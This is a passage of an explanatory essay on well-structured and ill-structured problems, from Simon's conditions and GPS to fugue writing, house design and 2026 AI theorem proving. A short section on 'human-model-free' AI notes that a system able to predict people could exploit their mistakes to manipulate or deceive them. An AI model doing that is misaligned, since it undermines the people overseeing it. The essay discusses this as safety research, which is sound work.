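# Well-structured, ill-structured and wicked problems, and which tasks depend on human judgment

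## What is a goal test, and why does it matter which tasks have one?

Psychologists, design theorists and computer scientists sort problems by how definitely anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A well-structured problem, such as a sum, a sudoku or a chess puzzle, has a definite test of success that a machine could apply. An ill-structured problem lacks some of that structure when work on it begins. For example, an architect whose client wants "a comfortable house" has to find out while designing it what the client would accept. Older writers use "well-defined" and "ill-defined" to mean nearly the same. In 1973 the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber called a class of public planning problems "wicked", such as what to do about poverty or where to put a motorway. People who face a wicked problem disagree about what the problem is and what would solve it.

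The distinction is nearly as old as research on artificial intelligence (AI), whose founders had to say what sort of task they hoped to give a machine. It now also matters in AI safety, where some researchers would like to build systems that know as little as possible about people. It is unclear how much such a system could do, because in many tasks people decide whether the result is a success.

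### Generate and test

On the simplest account a problem has two parts. One is a set of candidate answers. The other is a goal test, a procedure that determines whether a proposed answer solves the problem, or how good an answer it is. Anyone who has both parts can use the method that computer scientists call generate-and-test:

1. Produce a candidate.
2. Apply the goal test to it.
3. If the candidate passes, stop and report it.
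4. If it fails, return to step 1 with a new candidate.

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, a history of methods for factoring large numbers, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest from around 1960. Contestants had five minutes to factor 8051, that is, to write it as a product of smaller whole numbers. They only needed to try dividing by numbers from 2 to 89, because the square root of 8051 is a little under 90, and two factors above the square root would multiply to more than 8051. They could also skip any number that wasn't prime, since if 6 divided 8051, for example, 2 would too.

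So the solver starts dividing. Two fails, since 8051 is odd. Three leaves a remainder of 2, five leaves 1, seven leaves 1, and the failures continue up to 79, which leaves 72. The twenty-third prime, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. To check the answer, multiply: 83 × 90 is 7470, 83 × 7 is 581, and together they make 8051. (Strictly, this shows only that 83 and 97 are factors. If the question asks for prime factors, the checker must also confirm that both numbers are prime, which is one more mechanical procedure.)

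Pomerance was sure he could finish the divisions in the time allowed, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². This is a difference of two squares, so it equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), which is 83 × 97 again. Multiplying the two factors confirms the answer whether a student found it with the trick, by dividing by one prime after another, or by a lucky guess. Pomerance notes that people who factor large numbers can therefore do without a proof that their method works in general, because anyone can check the factor it produces.

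The history of factoring also shows that finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. In 1970, by Pomerance's account, mathematicians could barely factor hard numbers of 20 digits. By 1990 his algorithm, the quadratic sieve, had factored a 116-digit number. In 1994 it factored a 129-digit number that, according to an estimate in Martin Gardner's 1976 *Scientific American* column, would be safe for 40 quadrillion years. All of this progress was in finding the factors, since the goal test was still to multiply them and compare the product with the original number.

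### Recognising an answer and finding one

The founders of AI research included a way to check answers in their definition of a problem. McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues called a problem well-defined if someone can "test mechanically" whether a proposed answer is valid. They wrote this in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which asked for money to hold a workshop that many people regard as the start of the field. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), a survey of the field, Minsky asked for "some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable".

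Neither definition requires a way to find the answer. Both texts next consider the obvious method, trying every possible answer in order, and reject it as too slow. Minsky wrote that all well-defined problems are in one sense trivial, because a blind search through the possibilities will eventually reach a solution if one exists. But he put the number of move choices in a complete search at about 10^40 for checkers and about 10^120 for chess. A computer that used every particle in the galaxy would still take impossibly long to search chess completely. A well-defined problem can therefore be hopeless in practice. McCarthy (1996) also separated problems from procedures in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*. He held that the criterion for accepting a solution defines the problem, and that a person can understand the problem completely without having a method for solving it.

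The idea seems to have started with McCarthy, one of the four proposers of the workshop. When Minsky explains "well defined", he cites an earlier paper by McCarthy on the inversion of functions. In a draft *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982), McCarthy recalled that he had written the paper to clarify what the word "problem" means, and to study methods of solution that work backwards from the test alone, without common sense or facts about the subject. He added that the idea had not looked promising even at the time, and that he spent most of his effort on methods that did use knowledge.

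He was right that good solvers need knowledge. The trick with 8051 depends on knowing some algebra, and a chess program plays better if it can estimate how strong a position is. But this is knowledge of numbers and chess, and a solver with a mechanical goal test can reach a correct answer without knowing anything about human beings.

The two definitions differ slightly, since one uses "mechanically" and the other "systematic". A committee that votes on every proposal by fixed rules is systematic in a way, but no one would call it mechanical. Minsky's examples were theorem-proving and games with precise rules for play and scoring, so he probably didn't mean to include anything as loose as a committee. "Mechanically" is the stricter word and the safer one to keep, so a problem counts as well-structured only if a machine could apply its goal test. Not everyone considers that sufficient. Herbert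 Simon (1973), an economist and another founder of AI research, set out six conditions for a well-structured problem and then argued that no real boundary separates such problems from the rest.

### A problem with no multiplication

Now suppose that a town council has an empty site and gives the instruction "design a good park". A program could easily carry out step 1 of generate-and-test by arranging paths, ponds, trees and benches on a site plan in many different ways. It could not carry out step 2, because there is no operation to perform on a plan that returns "good" or "not good", as there was for 83 and 97, which anyone can check by multiplying them.

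Parts of the task do have tests. A program can compare the cost with the budget, the slope of the paths with what a wheelchair user can manage, and the size of the drains with the heaviest rain on record. A plan could pass all of these and still give the town a dull park that nobody walks in. The council could add requirements, such as at least 200 trees and a playground within five minutes' walk of the school, and a program could check those too. But whoever chose the number 200 relied on an opinion about what makes a park good.

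Building the park and seeing what happens doesn't help much either. If counters at the gates recorded 3,000 visitors a day, parents of small children might call the park a success, while people who had hoped for somewhere quiet could call it a failure without either group misreading the count.

The council could instead ask people only which of two plans they prefer. Minsky called a device that picks the better of any two attempts a comparator. He pointed out that a comparator cannot make a problem well-defined by itself, because it sets no goal. However good the current plan is, a better one may exist, so comparisons alone don't show when to stop searching. If the preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), a machine can at least make progress and return the best plan it has found when time runs out.

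Three residents are enough to break that condition. Suppose the first ranks three plans in the order A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In majority votes between pairs of plans, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A machine that keeps replacing its current plan with whatever beats it will cycle forever. Each resident's own ranking is consistent, so asking them more carefully would not help.

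### Systems that do not model people

The park is a judgment-dependent task because determining whether it has succeeded requires a person's verdict. An AI system working on such a task can ask someone for a verdict or try to predict what that person would say.

Asking people to judge every attempt is slow. Judging twenty-three park plans might take twenty-three public meetings, while twenty-three trial divisions take a few minutes with a pencil, and a computer search can easily run to millions of candidates. Evan Hubinger's survey *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes several variants of a common remedy in machine learning. Researchers collect human feedback on a limited number of attempts and use it to train a "reward model", a program that predicts how people would rate an attempt. The main system then searches for attempts that the reward model rates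 highly, and the reward model can rate as many as the search requires.

A reward model of this kind is a human model, meaning any part of an AI system that represents or predicts what people think, want or do. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, apply the term to models that learn human preferences from what people say, do or approve of, and also to models that imitate other aspects of human thought and behaviour. A human-model-free system is an AI system designed to work without human models.

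The main reason to want a system that knows little about people is that it is further from being able to manipulate or deceive them. A system that can predict people well can also predict what mistakes they will make and what they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant add that when a system without this knowledge produces a design that looks good, the people who inspect it have better grounds for believing that it is good, because the system had no model of their approval to aim at.

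Hubinger's survey describes one concrete design along these lines, called STEM AI. Its builders would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to make sure it was not thinking about anything else. The survey gives protein folding as an example of a valuable problem that would suit this design.

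The leading AI systems of 2026 are far from this. They learn from huge quantities of human writing, and they behave enough like humans that some researchers treat them as computational hypotheses about the human mind, as *CogGym* (2026) reports. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima, 2025) proposed that safety evaluations should measure a model's theory of mind, its ability to work out what others believe and intend, because this ability bears on deception.

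Developers sometimes try to keep knowledge of a particular subject out of a model. Filtering the training data works against some unwanted capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which gives virology papers as an example of data that could make a model more useful for dangerous biology. Knowledge of people would presumably be much harder to filter out than virology, because almost everything people write contains some of it.

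A program that factors numbers does not need to model people, because multiplying the factors shows whether an answer is correct. For tasks like the park, where people's judgment decides whether the result is a success, it is less clear whether a system that does not model people can do the task.

A system might still be able to design the park in at least two ways, though it is not obvious that either works. It could draw the plans and leave all the judging to the residents. Or the residents could first write down what they want in a form that a machine can check, which would make the park a problem more like 8051. But a system that learns from the residents' verdicts begins to build a model of them, and a plan can meet every requirement on a written list without being a park that anyone wanted.

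## When is a problem well structured?

If the residents wrote down their wishes in a form that a machine could check, the problem of designing the park would have a goal test. The machine would still need a way to represent the possible parks, the changes it could make to a plan, and how those changes would affect the actual ground and trees. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon listed requirements of this kind and asked whether any problem meets them all.

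Simon objected that "ill structured" was a leftover category, like "unidentified flying object", which people applied to any problem that wasn't well structured. It is very hard to show that a leftover category is empty, because every case has to be explained first. So Simon began with well-structured problems. He thought nobody could formally define them, and instead listed six characteristics that people had required of them at one time or another. A problem is well structured to the extent that it has some or all of these characteristics.

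### The six conditions

Here are the conditions in plain words, each with a problem that does not meet it. Only the robot and the chess move are Simon's examples.

1. The problem has a definite goal test, and a machine could carry it out. "Design a good park" fails.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal state and every other state that the solver might reach or consider. Suppose a station manager wants fewer than ten pigeons on the roof at noon. Anyone can count pigeons, but the answer might be netting, a trained hawk, a lid for the bins or a feeding place across the road, and nobody could write down in advance everything worth considering.
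3. The problem space can also represent the moves from one state to another, both the legal moves and any others that the solver might want to think about. A chemist can draw a target molecule and every molecule on the shelf, but chemists still discover new reactions, so no list of the moves between molecules is complete.
4. Any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem fits into one or more problem spaces. If the only space for factoring 8051 consists of trial divisions and their remainders, it has no place for the fact that 8051 is 90² − 7².
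5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's account of what each action does matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy. A robot crossing a kitchen fails, since its internal map leaves out almost everything about the room, and its wheels may slip on a tile that the map shows as dry.
6. All of this holds with practicable amounts of computation and search. Choosing the best move in chess fails, because a program would have to search the rest of the game to establish that a move is best.

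The requirement that computation be practicable applies to each basic step, such as making one move or applying the goal test once, and not to the total number of steps. Factoring a 129-digit number meets this requirement because one multiplication checks a pair of factors, even if finding them took a long time. But in chess, applying the test "is this the best move?" even once requires the whole search.

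Hardly anything outside a computer could meet the requirement of complete accuracy about the world. Simon gave Terry Winograd's program for moving toy blocks as an example of a system that met it. The blocks existed only inside the computer, so the program's description of them was complete and correct.

### What the General Problem Solver needed

Simon compared his list with the requirements of the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that he and Allen Newell had helped write in the late 1950s. They called it general because it could work on any problem put into the right form. GPS compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks up an operator that tends to reduce that difference. If the operator does not fit the current state, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the state until it does.

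*General Problem Solver*, a reference page on instructional design, reproduces a run in which the program proves a small theorem in logic. Partway through, the program rejects a subgoal because it is no easier than one it already has. Late in the run, it has produced the expression "(P or Q) and R", and its goal is "(Q or P) and R". It compares the two and finds that their left-hand parts differ. It then applies a rule that swaps the two sides of an "or", finds that the result matches the goal, and stops.

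GPS needed five things before it could start, and Simon matched them to the first four of his conditions.

| What GPS needed | In the logic run | Simon's condition |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the goal, or a test for it | "(Q or P) and R" | A definite goal test |
| Terms for describing states | Letters joined by words such as "and" and "or" | States that fit in a problem space |
| Operators, with conditions for applying them | The rule that swaps the sides of an "or" | Moves that fit in a problem space |
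| Differences, with tests to detect them | "The letters are in a different order" | Knowledge that fits in a problem space |
| A table connecting differences to operators | "For a difference in order, try the swapping rule" | Knowledge that fits in a problem space |

Accuracy about the laws of nature is irrelevant to GPS because it only writes down new expressions. Simon assumed that a computer could carry out each test and apply each operator in a reasonable time. He added that some problems in the proper form might have no solution, and that others might need an impossible number of steps.

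Although any problem that GPS can accept seems well structured at first, its users had to do a good deal of work before the program could begin. They, not the program, identified the order of the letters as a difference worth detecting and the swapping rule as the thing to try.

### Is proving theorems well structured?

Simon next looked for problems that might meet all six conditions. Proving a theorem in formal logic seemed about as strong a candidate as he could find. A mechanical proof checker provides the goal test by confirming that each line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. The task doesn't involve acting on the world, and each step takes little computation.

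Even defining the states and moves causes some trouble. If the states are all the correctly written formulas, the solver cannot consider any other expression. The rules of inference determine the legal moves, but a solver may sensibly consider working backwards from a formula it has not yet proved, which is not a legal step in a proof.

The knowledge people bring to a problem makes it harder to say whether the problem is well structured. People who prove theorems draw analogies with other proofs, reason about the logic from outside it, or use a model of it. Simon's example of a model is the truth table. Take the statement "either P implies Q, or Q implies P". Deriving it from a short list of axioms takes some skill, but a truth table shows that it is true in all four combinations of truth values for P and Q. The logic's own axioms and rules don't include truth values or tables.

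An old puzzle shows how much such outside knowledge can matter. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. A program that tries one placement after another must work through a huge number of partial coverings, all of which fail. Someone who thinks about the colours of the squares can see within a minute that no covering exists. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. But colour does not affect where a domino can go, so someone who defines the problem space by placements has no reason to include it.

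Simon did not think that only people had this ability, and he cited programs that already used analogies and reasoned about a logic from outside it. He argued that under some definitions, a problem is well structured only if the solver's resources are fixed in advance, so proving a theorem is an ill-structured problem if the proof relies on an idea that "occurs" to the solver halfway through. He added in a footnote that his argument did not depend on the famous results about undecidable or incomplete logics. He was concerned only with what a solver could do with a reasonable amount of computation.

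In 1973 that was not much, and theorem-proving programs usually failed on difficult theorems because the spaces they had to search were enormous. People sometimes said that the programs could succeed only if they had ingenuity. Simon replied that ingenuity, whatever it is, generally means going beyond the given problem space, and so into the wider world of ill-structured problems.

### The theorems of 2026

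AI systems now prove some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which solves a problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. About 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel and exchanging messages, found the proof in 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step.

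The result bears first on the goal test. Mechanical proof checkers existed when Simon wrote, but mathematicians rarely used them on research of this kind because writing proofs for them was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). So although the goal test for research mathematics was mechanical in principle, in practice experts read each other's proofs. The 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra spent on the Lean version brought mechanical checking much closer to being practical.

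People had also made the question precise before any agent started. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, had published four exact statements labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI gave different statements to different groups of agents, and the system established C and D.

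Simon's remark about ingenuity has held up well for the condition about knowledge. The agents did not stay inside a space of legal inferences, since they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, traces their approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Scientific American, the two realised that an often-overlooked piece of the equations might be enough to break them.

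OpenAI's staff also changed the agents' problem while they were working on it. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. Near the end of the 88 hours, an agent was therefore working with a good deal of information that was not in the original problem statement. Under the strict notion that Simon described, the problem was ill structured, even though it had a perfect goal test.

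The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) on Navier–Stokes alone. But a single inference already took little enough computation in 1973 to meet Simon's requirement. In 2026, a solver could take far more of these steps and chose them far better.

In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A continuous matching roughly means that one space can be stretched into the other without tearing, and a smooth matching also has no creases in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to show how the two can differ. The function matches the points of two lines continuously, but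 its inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find a space that matches the sphere continuously but has no smooth matching with it.

Lean accepted a proof that such a space exists, but the theorem it checked doesn't cover the further results in OpenAI's six papers, including that there are infinitely many such spaces. One of the papers also proves the main result in a different way, using "lasagna modules", a tool that the mathematician Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison joked that this second proof might be nonsense, since it had no Lean version yet, and invited readers to have their AIs write one. So the release included one proof that a computer had checked and another that still needed either experts or more programming to check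 it.

A proof checker also cannot determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture. Somebody has to read it and compare. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) did this for the main theorem and found that it negates a version of the conjecture adapted from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The files behind the proof run to almost 328,000 lines, but a person can read the statement at the top of them in a few minutes. (The definitions that the statement relies on take longer.)

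Neither result bears on Simon's condition about the laws of nature. The Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations, and a real fluid cannot reach infinite speed. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that a solution would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because they already understand what computer simulations of fluids can and can't do. An engineer who uses the equations to design a wing still has to find out how well they describe the behavior of real air.

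### Is chess well structured?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede ask in *After Math* (2026) whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but none has worked out the best move from the opening position, which is the sense of "solved" that mattered to Simon.

The best move in chess is definite in principle, but in practice a program looks some moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the best score on an evaluation function, a formula for estimating how good a position is. A simple version gives nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's.

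Simon pointed out that this replaces chess with an approximate game in which winning means getting the highest score. The approximate game is well structured, but a program can win it and still lose at real chess. For example, it may capture a pawn because it looks only four moves ahead, and then lose its queen on the sixth move.

When the opponent makes a reply that the program did not predict, the program has to recalculate with the new information. It can undo a move in its search, but not one it has made on the board. Simon argued that the player keeps redefining the problem as the game goes on. He concluded that chess is well structured "in the small", when the player is considering a single move, and ill structured "in the large", over the whole game.

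He supported this with the modest ability of the best programs of his day. That evidence is out of date, because modern programs rely on far better evaluations. A weaker form of the argument still holds. The approximate game is now much closer to the real one, so chess is better structured for a modern program than for one in 1973, though the rules have not changed.

Still, it seems odd to call chess ill structured, since nobody needs to argue about whether a finished game ended in checkmate. Rittel and Webber, writing in the same year as Simon, used a chess problem as an example of a "tame" problem, one whose mission is clear and whose solution people can recognise. A chess program lacks a quick and exact way to test a move in the middle of the game. Enough computation would provide an exact test, without anyone's opinion about what makes a move good.

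### Structure depends on the solver

Simon concluded from logic and chess that "definiteness of problem structure is largely an illusion". The illusion comes from confusing an idealised problem, for a solver with unlimited power, with the problem that an actual solver faces with limited time and memory. In chess, the idealised problem is to find the best move, whereas an actual solver looks for the move that scores highest.

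This means that whether a problem is well structured depends on the solver as well as the problem. For example, what counts as "practicable amounts of computation" depends on the computer and, as Simon added, on how long it will keep working on the problem. Structure is also a matter of degree, since a problem can meet some conditions and not others, or meet one only roughly.

His boldest claim, which he considered only a slight exaggeration, was that the only well-structured problems are ill-structured ones that someone has formalized for a solver. The users of GPS formalized such problems when they chose its differences and its table, and the Clay Institute did so when it reduced a broad question about fluids to four statements.

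Formalizing a problem can leave out part of what people wanted from it. Tao valued the Navier–Stokes problem mainly as a source of new mathematics, and he warned in the same September post that a largely AI-generated solution could "contaminate" it for that purpose. In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked several new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The results included proofs that both the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether mathematicians have digested it.

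If people do so much of the work in advance, a critic might suspect that they do all the real problem solving and the machine only finishes the job. Simon and Newell replied that, if this were true, someone given a series of problems of the same kind would find only the first one difficult, because after that the problem space would be ready. But later problems can be difficult too, as they are in sudoku. The reply shows that solving a formalized problem can be hard, but not that formalizing one is easy, and Simon granted that people spend much of their effort on formalizing.

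His claim that structure depends on the solver's power fits some of the conditions better than others. A faster computer can search more of the chess game, and a solver with more knowledge can use an idea like the colours of the squares. But more computing power alone does not help the town council tell whether a park is good, because nobody has settled what the test should be.

In a 1969 chapter that Simon cites, Newell had characterised ill-structured problems differently, as those for which only weak methods are available. A weak method is a general one that requires little knowledge of the problem but gives little assurance of solving it. Generate-and-test, for example, works on almost anything, but often very slowly. A strong method, such as the quadratic formula, works only on a narrow class of problems but reliably gives the answer. On this view too, a problem can become better structured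 without itself changing, as when a mathematician invents a better method for solving it. Simon preferred not to assume that the methods for ill-structured problems had to be weak.

Yet even generate-and-test requires a goal test, so a solver that starts work on the park without one must acquire it along the way.

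## How can a machine work on a problem that begins without a goal test?

Simon argued that a solver can gather a problem's requirements while working on it, mostly by retrieving each one from memory when it becomes relevant. He developed this idea in the second half of his 1973 paper and credited it to an earlier study of a man writing a fugue.

### One requirement and a piano

Around 1960 the psychologist Walter Reitman and the pianist Marta Sánchez had a composer write a fugue at the piano and say what he was thinking as he worked. A fugue is a piece in which several voices take up the same theme in overlapping versions. Reitman and Sánchez both worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, as Simon did. They taped at least five sessions, and the transcript ran to 150 pages, according to *On fugues and functionalism* (2020), a talk on the history of the study.

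Reitman wrote that the composer's main initial requirement was "that the end product be a fugue". He called this an open constraint, meaning a requirement that is not fully specified. Musical tradition defines much of what a fugue is, but nobody can work out from it which notes to write.

The composer supplied most of the other requirements himself. Early on he wanted a counter-melody, a second line to sound against the theme. He tried one based on "enlarged syncopation" and dropped it at once because "it's repetitive of the theme itself". He could not have applied that test before he had a theme. Bell (2021), in *Two Musical Episodes at the Piano Keyboard*, reports that Reitman called this "constraint proliferation", meaning that what the composer has already written leads him to add requirements for what comes next. The composer also spoke several times of writing "pianistically", so that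 the music would suit the piano, though nobody had mentioned that requirement when setting him the task.

Reitman had hoped to explain all this with GPS, Simon and Newell's problem-solving program, but important parts of the composer's behaviour did not fit the early versions. GPS worked on one thing at a time in a strict order. Reitman therefore designed a new program, Argus, in which an unexpected idea could interrupt the current task. He still expected a program that could compose fugues to be some years away.

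The study followed only one composer, and talking may have changed how he worked. He once complained that it was hard to compose with someone around and while "having to speak". But the study gave Simon a detailed record of a person starting with almost no requirements and ending with a finished piece.

### Designing a house

Simon told much the same story about an architect designing a house. He assumed that the architect wants to be creative, because one who takes a standard plan off the shelf has a far easier problem. The creative architect starts without a goal test and without a list of the possibilities. The house could be a geodesic dome or an A-frame, and the materials could include marble, plexiglass, camel hides or ice. (Simon assured his readers that somebody had used ice.)

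The client partly defines the goals by describing the family's needs and stating a budget. Talking with the architect brings out more, but the goals remain far from complete. People expect the client to specify less when the architect is more distinguished.

The architect works out some global specifications, such as the total floor area, from the family's needs. The task also brings to mind a rough order of work and other matters to settle early, including the features of the lot, the number of storeys, the style and the type of frame. The architect then divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, as Reitman had divided a fugue into an exposition, a development and a conclusion. The structure has supports, a roof, outer walls and utilities, and the utilities include plumbing, wiring and heating.

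When the architect reaches the heating, the client may have said only that the house should be comfortable. But thinking about heating reminds the architect of some more definite requirements, or prompts a look in a handbook. The system should keep the house at 70°F, and the lowest outside temperature to expect is −5°F. Each square foot of wall also lets through a certain amount of heat per hour for every degree of difference between inside and outside. Simon called this amount k and did not give it a value. Suppose that k is 0.1 British thermal units (BTU), and that the walls and roof cover 3,000 square feet. The difference in temperature is 70 − (−5) = 75 degrees, so on the coldest day the house loses

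0.1 × 3,000 × 75 = 22,500 BTU per hour.

The furnace must deliver 22,500 BTU per hour, so one that delivers 20,000 fails and one that delivers 30,000 passes. The architect can now use generate-and-test, going through a catalogue of furnaces, checking each one's output, and taking the cheapest that passes. A machine could apply this test to one small part of the problem, even though the overall goal of "a comfortable house" had no goal test.

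### A memory that interrupts the solver

Simon drew a diagram of a system that works in this way. It contains a problem solver much like GPS, which operates on an "immediate problem space" of current goals, constraints and specifications, together with ways of generating alternatives. It also contains a noticing and evoking mechanism. This mechanism recognises familiar features in the immediate problem space and retrieves, or "evokes", related information from a large long-term memory. The two take turns. For the heating, a few turns might go like this:

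1. The solver adds a heating system to the plan.
2. The mechanism recognises the heating system and evokes the two temperatures and the formula for heat loss.
3. The solver calculates the heat loss and finds a furnace that can replace it.
4. The mechanism recognises the furnace and evokes the need for a chimney, so the solver now has a new problem about the roof.

The mechanism could consist of "productions", which are rules of the form "if this feature is present, retrieve that information". The retrieved information can interrupt the solver at any time, as ideas could interrupt Argus.

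Simon argued that collecting every requirement at the start would not turn the job into one large well-structured problem, because the solver can use only a few pieces of information at once. Most of what a large memory holds is irrelevant at any given moment. Even with everything relevant in one place, the solver would still have to find the right piece at the right time, and to an observer its problem would still seem to keep changing. So the architect, like the chess player, works on a problem that is well structured at each moment but ill structured over the whole job.

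Requirements can also come from other people's memories. Simon quoted Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and an assistant began by stating in general terms the speed, range, weapons and armour they wanted. The Director of Naval Construction drew up several rough schemes and forecast the size and cost of each. Once the Sea Lords had agreed on the general design, the specialists joined in. The Engineer-in-Chief helped to place the engines and funnels, the Director of Naval Ordnance helped to place the guns and magazines, and others dealt with torpedoes, lighting, boats, anchors and wireless. About fourteen departments had a say in the final details. Simon treated these experts as a long-term memory distributed among the navy's offices, from which the designers retrieved requirements by consulting the relevant office.

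A robot gets its corrections from the outside world. If its wheels slip on the kitchen tiles, it can correct its position on the map and plan again. Simon called this kind of temporary change "adaptation" or "feedback". If the robot permanently changes its rule for how far its wheels carry it on tiles, it has learned. In both cases, he thought, the robot can use the new information exactly as the architect uses a remembered requirement.

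### Forgotten requirements

Simon admitted that a solver that deals with requirements a few at a time can lose track of them. Suppose the architect chooses the 30,000 BTU furnace and a month later, while working on the living room, replaces 300 square feet of wall with single-pane windows. Single glass loses about 1 BTU per hour per square foot per degree, ten times as much as the wall. The windows lose 300 × 1 × 75 = 22,500 BTU per hour and the other 2,700 square feet lose 20,250, for a total of 42,750. The furnace is now too small, but an architect thinking about the view from the living room has no particular reason to remember it.

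Other requirements may never come to mind. An architect who never thinks about noise may put a bedroom next to the boiler. Even an architect who thinks of everything doesn't always predict the result correctly. Simon mentioned that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and that New York's air changed the colour of the Seagram Building.

The order of the steps also affects the design. An architect who draws the facade first and fits the rooms behind it will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Simon thought that differences in style could come from the order of work as easily as from a deliberate choice of style.

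Good training reduces these risks. Architects learn to divide a house into parts that affect each other as little as possible, and to settle early any decision that affects all of them. The navy took more elaborate precautions, including round-table conferences to discuss requirements that turned out to conflict.

A program could also have caught the mistake with the furnace. *A Knowledge Representation for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Croker and Dhar, 1990) describes one that chooses an option from each of several lists, such as a list of furnaces and a list of windows, without violating any constraint. A constraint can require one statement to be true if certain others are. For example, if the house has 300 square feet of single glass, the furnace must deliver at least 42,750 BTU per hour. One component makes the choices, and another works out what they imply and reports any contradiction.

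Croker and Dhar listed fugues and houses among the problems that people can put into this form, but they relied on an expert in the subject to divide up the problem and recognise the constraints. The program tracks every constraint the user enters and can revise its solution when the user changes the problem, but it does not generate new constraints.

### Is it only a matter of memory?

The programs of 1973 stored very little knowledge, and Simon saw this as their main limitation. He suggested that ill-structured problems might differ from well-structured ones only in how much knowledge the solver has to draw on. Almost any problem can appear ill structured to a solver with a large memory, because the next thing the solver retrieves may change the problem. Researchers could therefore extend the methods that already worked on puzzles and games, without inventing a qualitatively new process.

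He had some evidence for this. A chess program from the 1950s proposed moves in response to features of the position, such as a threat to the king. Simon and J. R. Hayes had also recently written a program that read ordinary-language instructions for simple problems and turned them into input for a solver like GPS. But he acknowledged that nobody had much experience with large memories, and that unforeseen difficulties might emerge.

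Half a century later, Simon seems to have been right about the importance of memory. Language models have been trained on more text than any architect could read, and they can produce the usual indoor temperature, the formula for heat loss or the conventions of a fugue when a task calls for it. It is harder to say whether this took a new kind of process. Simon expected designers to choose the format of a system's memory, such as a network of labelled lists, but a language model acquires both its knowledge and the format for storing it in training. One could call that a new mechanism or a new way of building the old one.

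The theory has a more serious gap. It explains how the architect comes to think of 70°F at the right moment, but not why 70 is the right number. The other figures in the calculation depend on the weather, the material and the size of the house, which instruments can measure. The architect uses 70 because people feel comfortable at about that temperature. Had the architect misremembered it as 50, the evoking mechanism would have worked the same way. The calculation would have given a heat loss of 16,500 BTU per hour, so the 20,000 BTU furnace would have passed and left the family cold.

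The other examples depend on people in a similar way. The composer decided that the counter-melody should not repeat the theme. The navy's conferences looked for the compromises that would "least impair the value of the ship", and the Board had to approve the completed design. Simon's diagram doesn't determine what makes a ship valuable, or which of two conflicting requirements should take priority. The robot needs less help, because it can find out from the floor whether its wheels have slipped, but somebody still has to tell it where to go.

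Simon could fairly reply that he was explaining how architects work, not justifying their standards. Knowledge of what people find comfortable could also be stored in a machine's memory. I think this reply saves his claim that no new process is needed.

But it also means that some of the knowledge that structures a problem is about people. A system with no model of humans could take 70°F from a handbook as a bare number, because somebody had already found out what temperature people like and written it down. No handbook lists what a particular town wants from its park.

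### Who structures the problem for an AI system?

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argued that AI had succeeded only on problems that people had already structured. People chose the problem, the training data, the network design, the measure of progress and the wording of the prompt, while the machine adjusted numerical parameters. Roitblat called this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and compared the machine to a runner who drives nearly all of a marathon course and then walks across the finish line.

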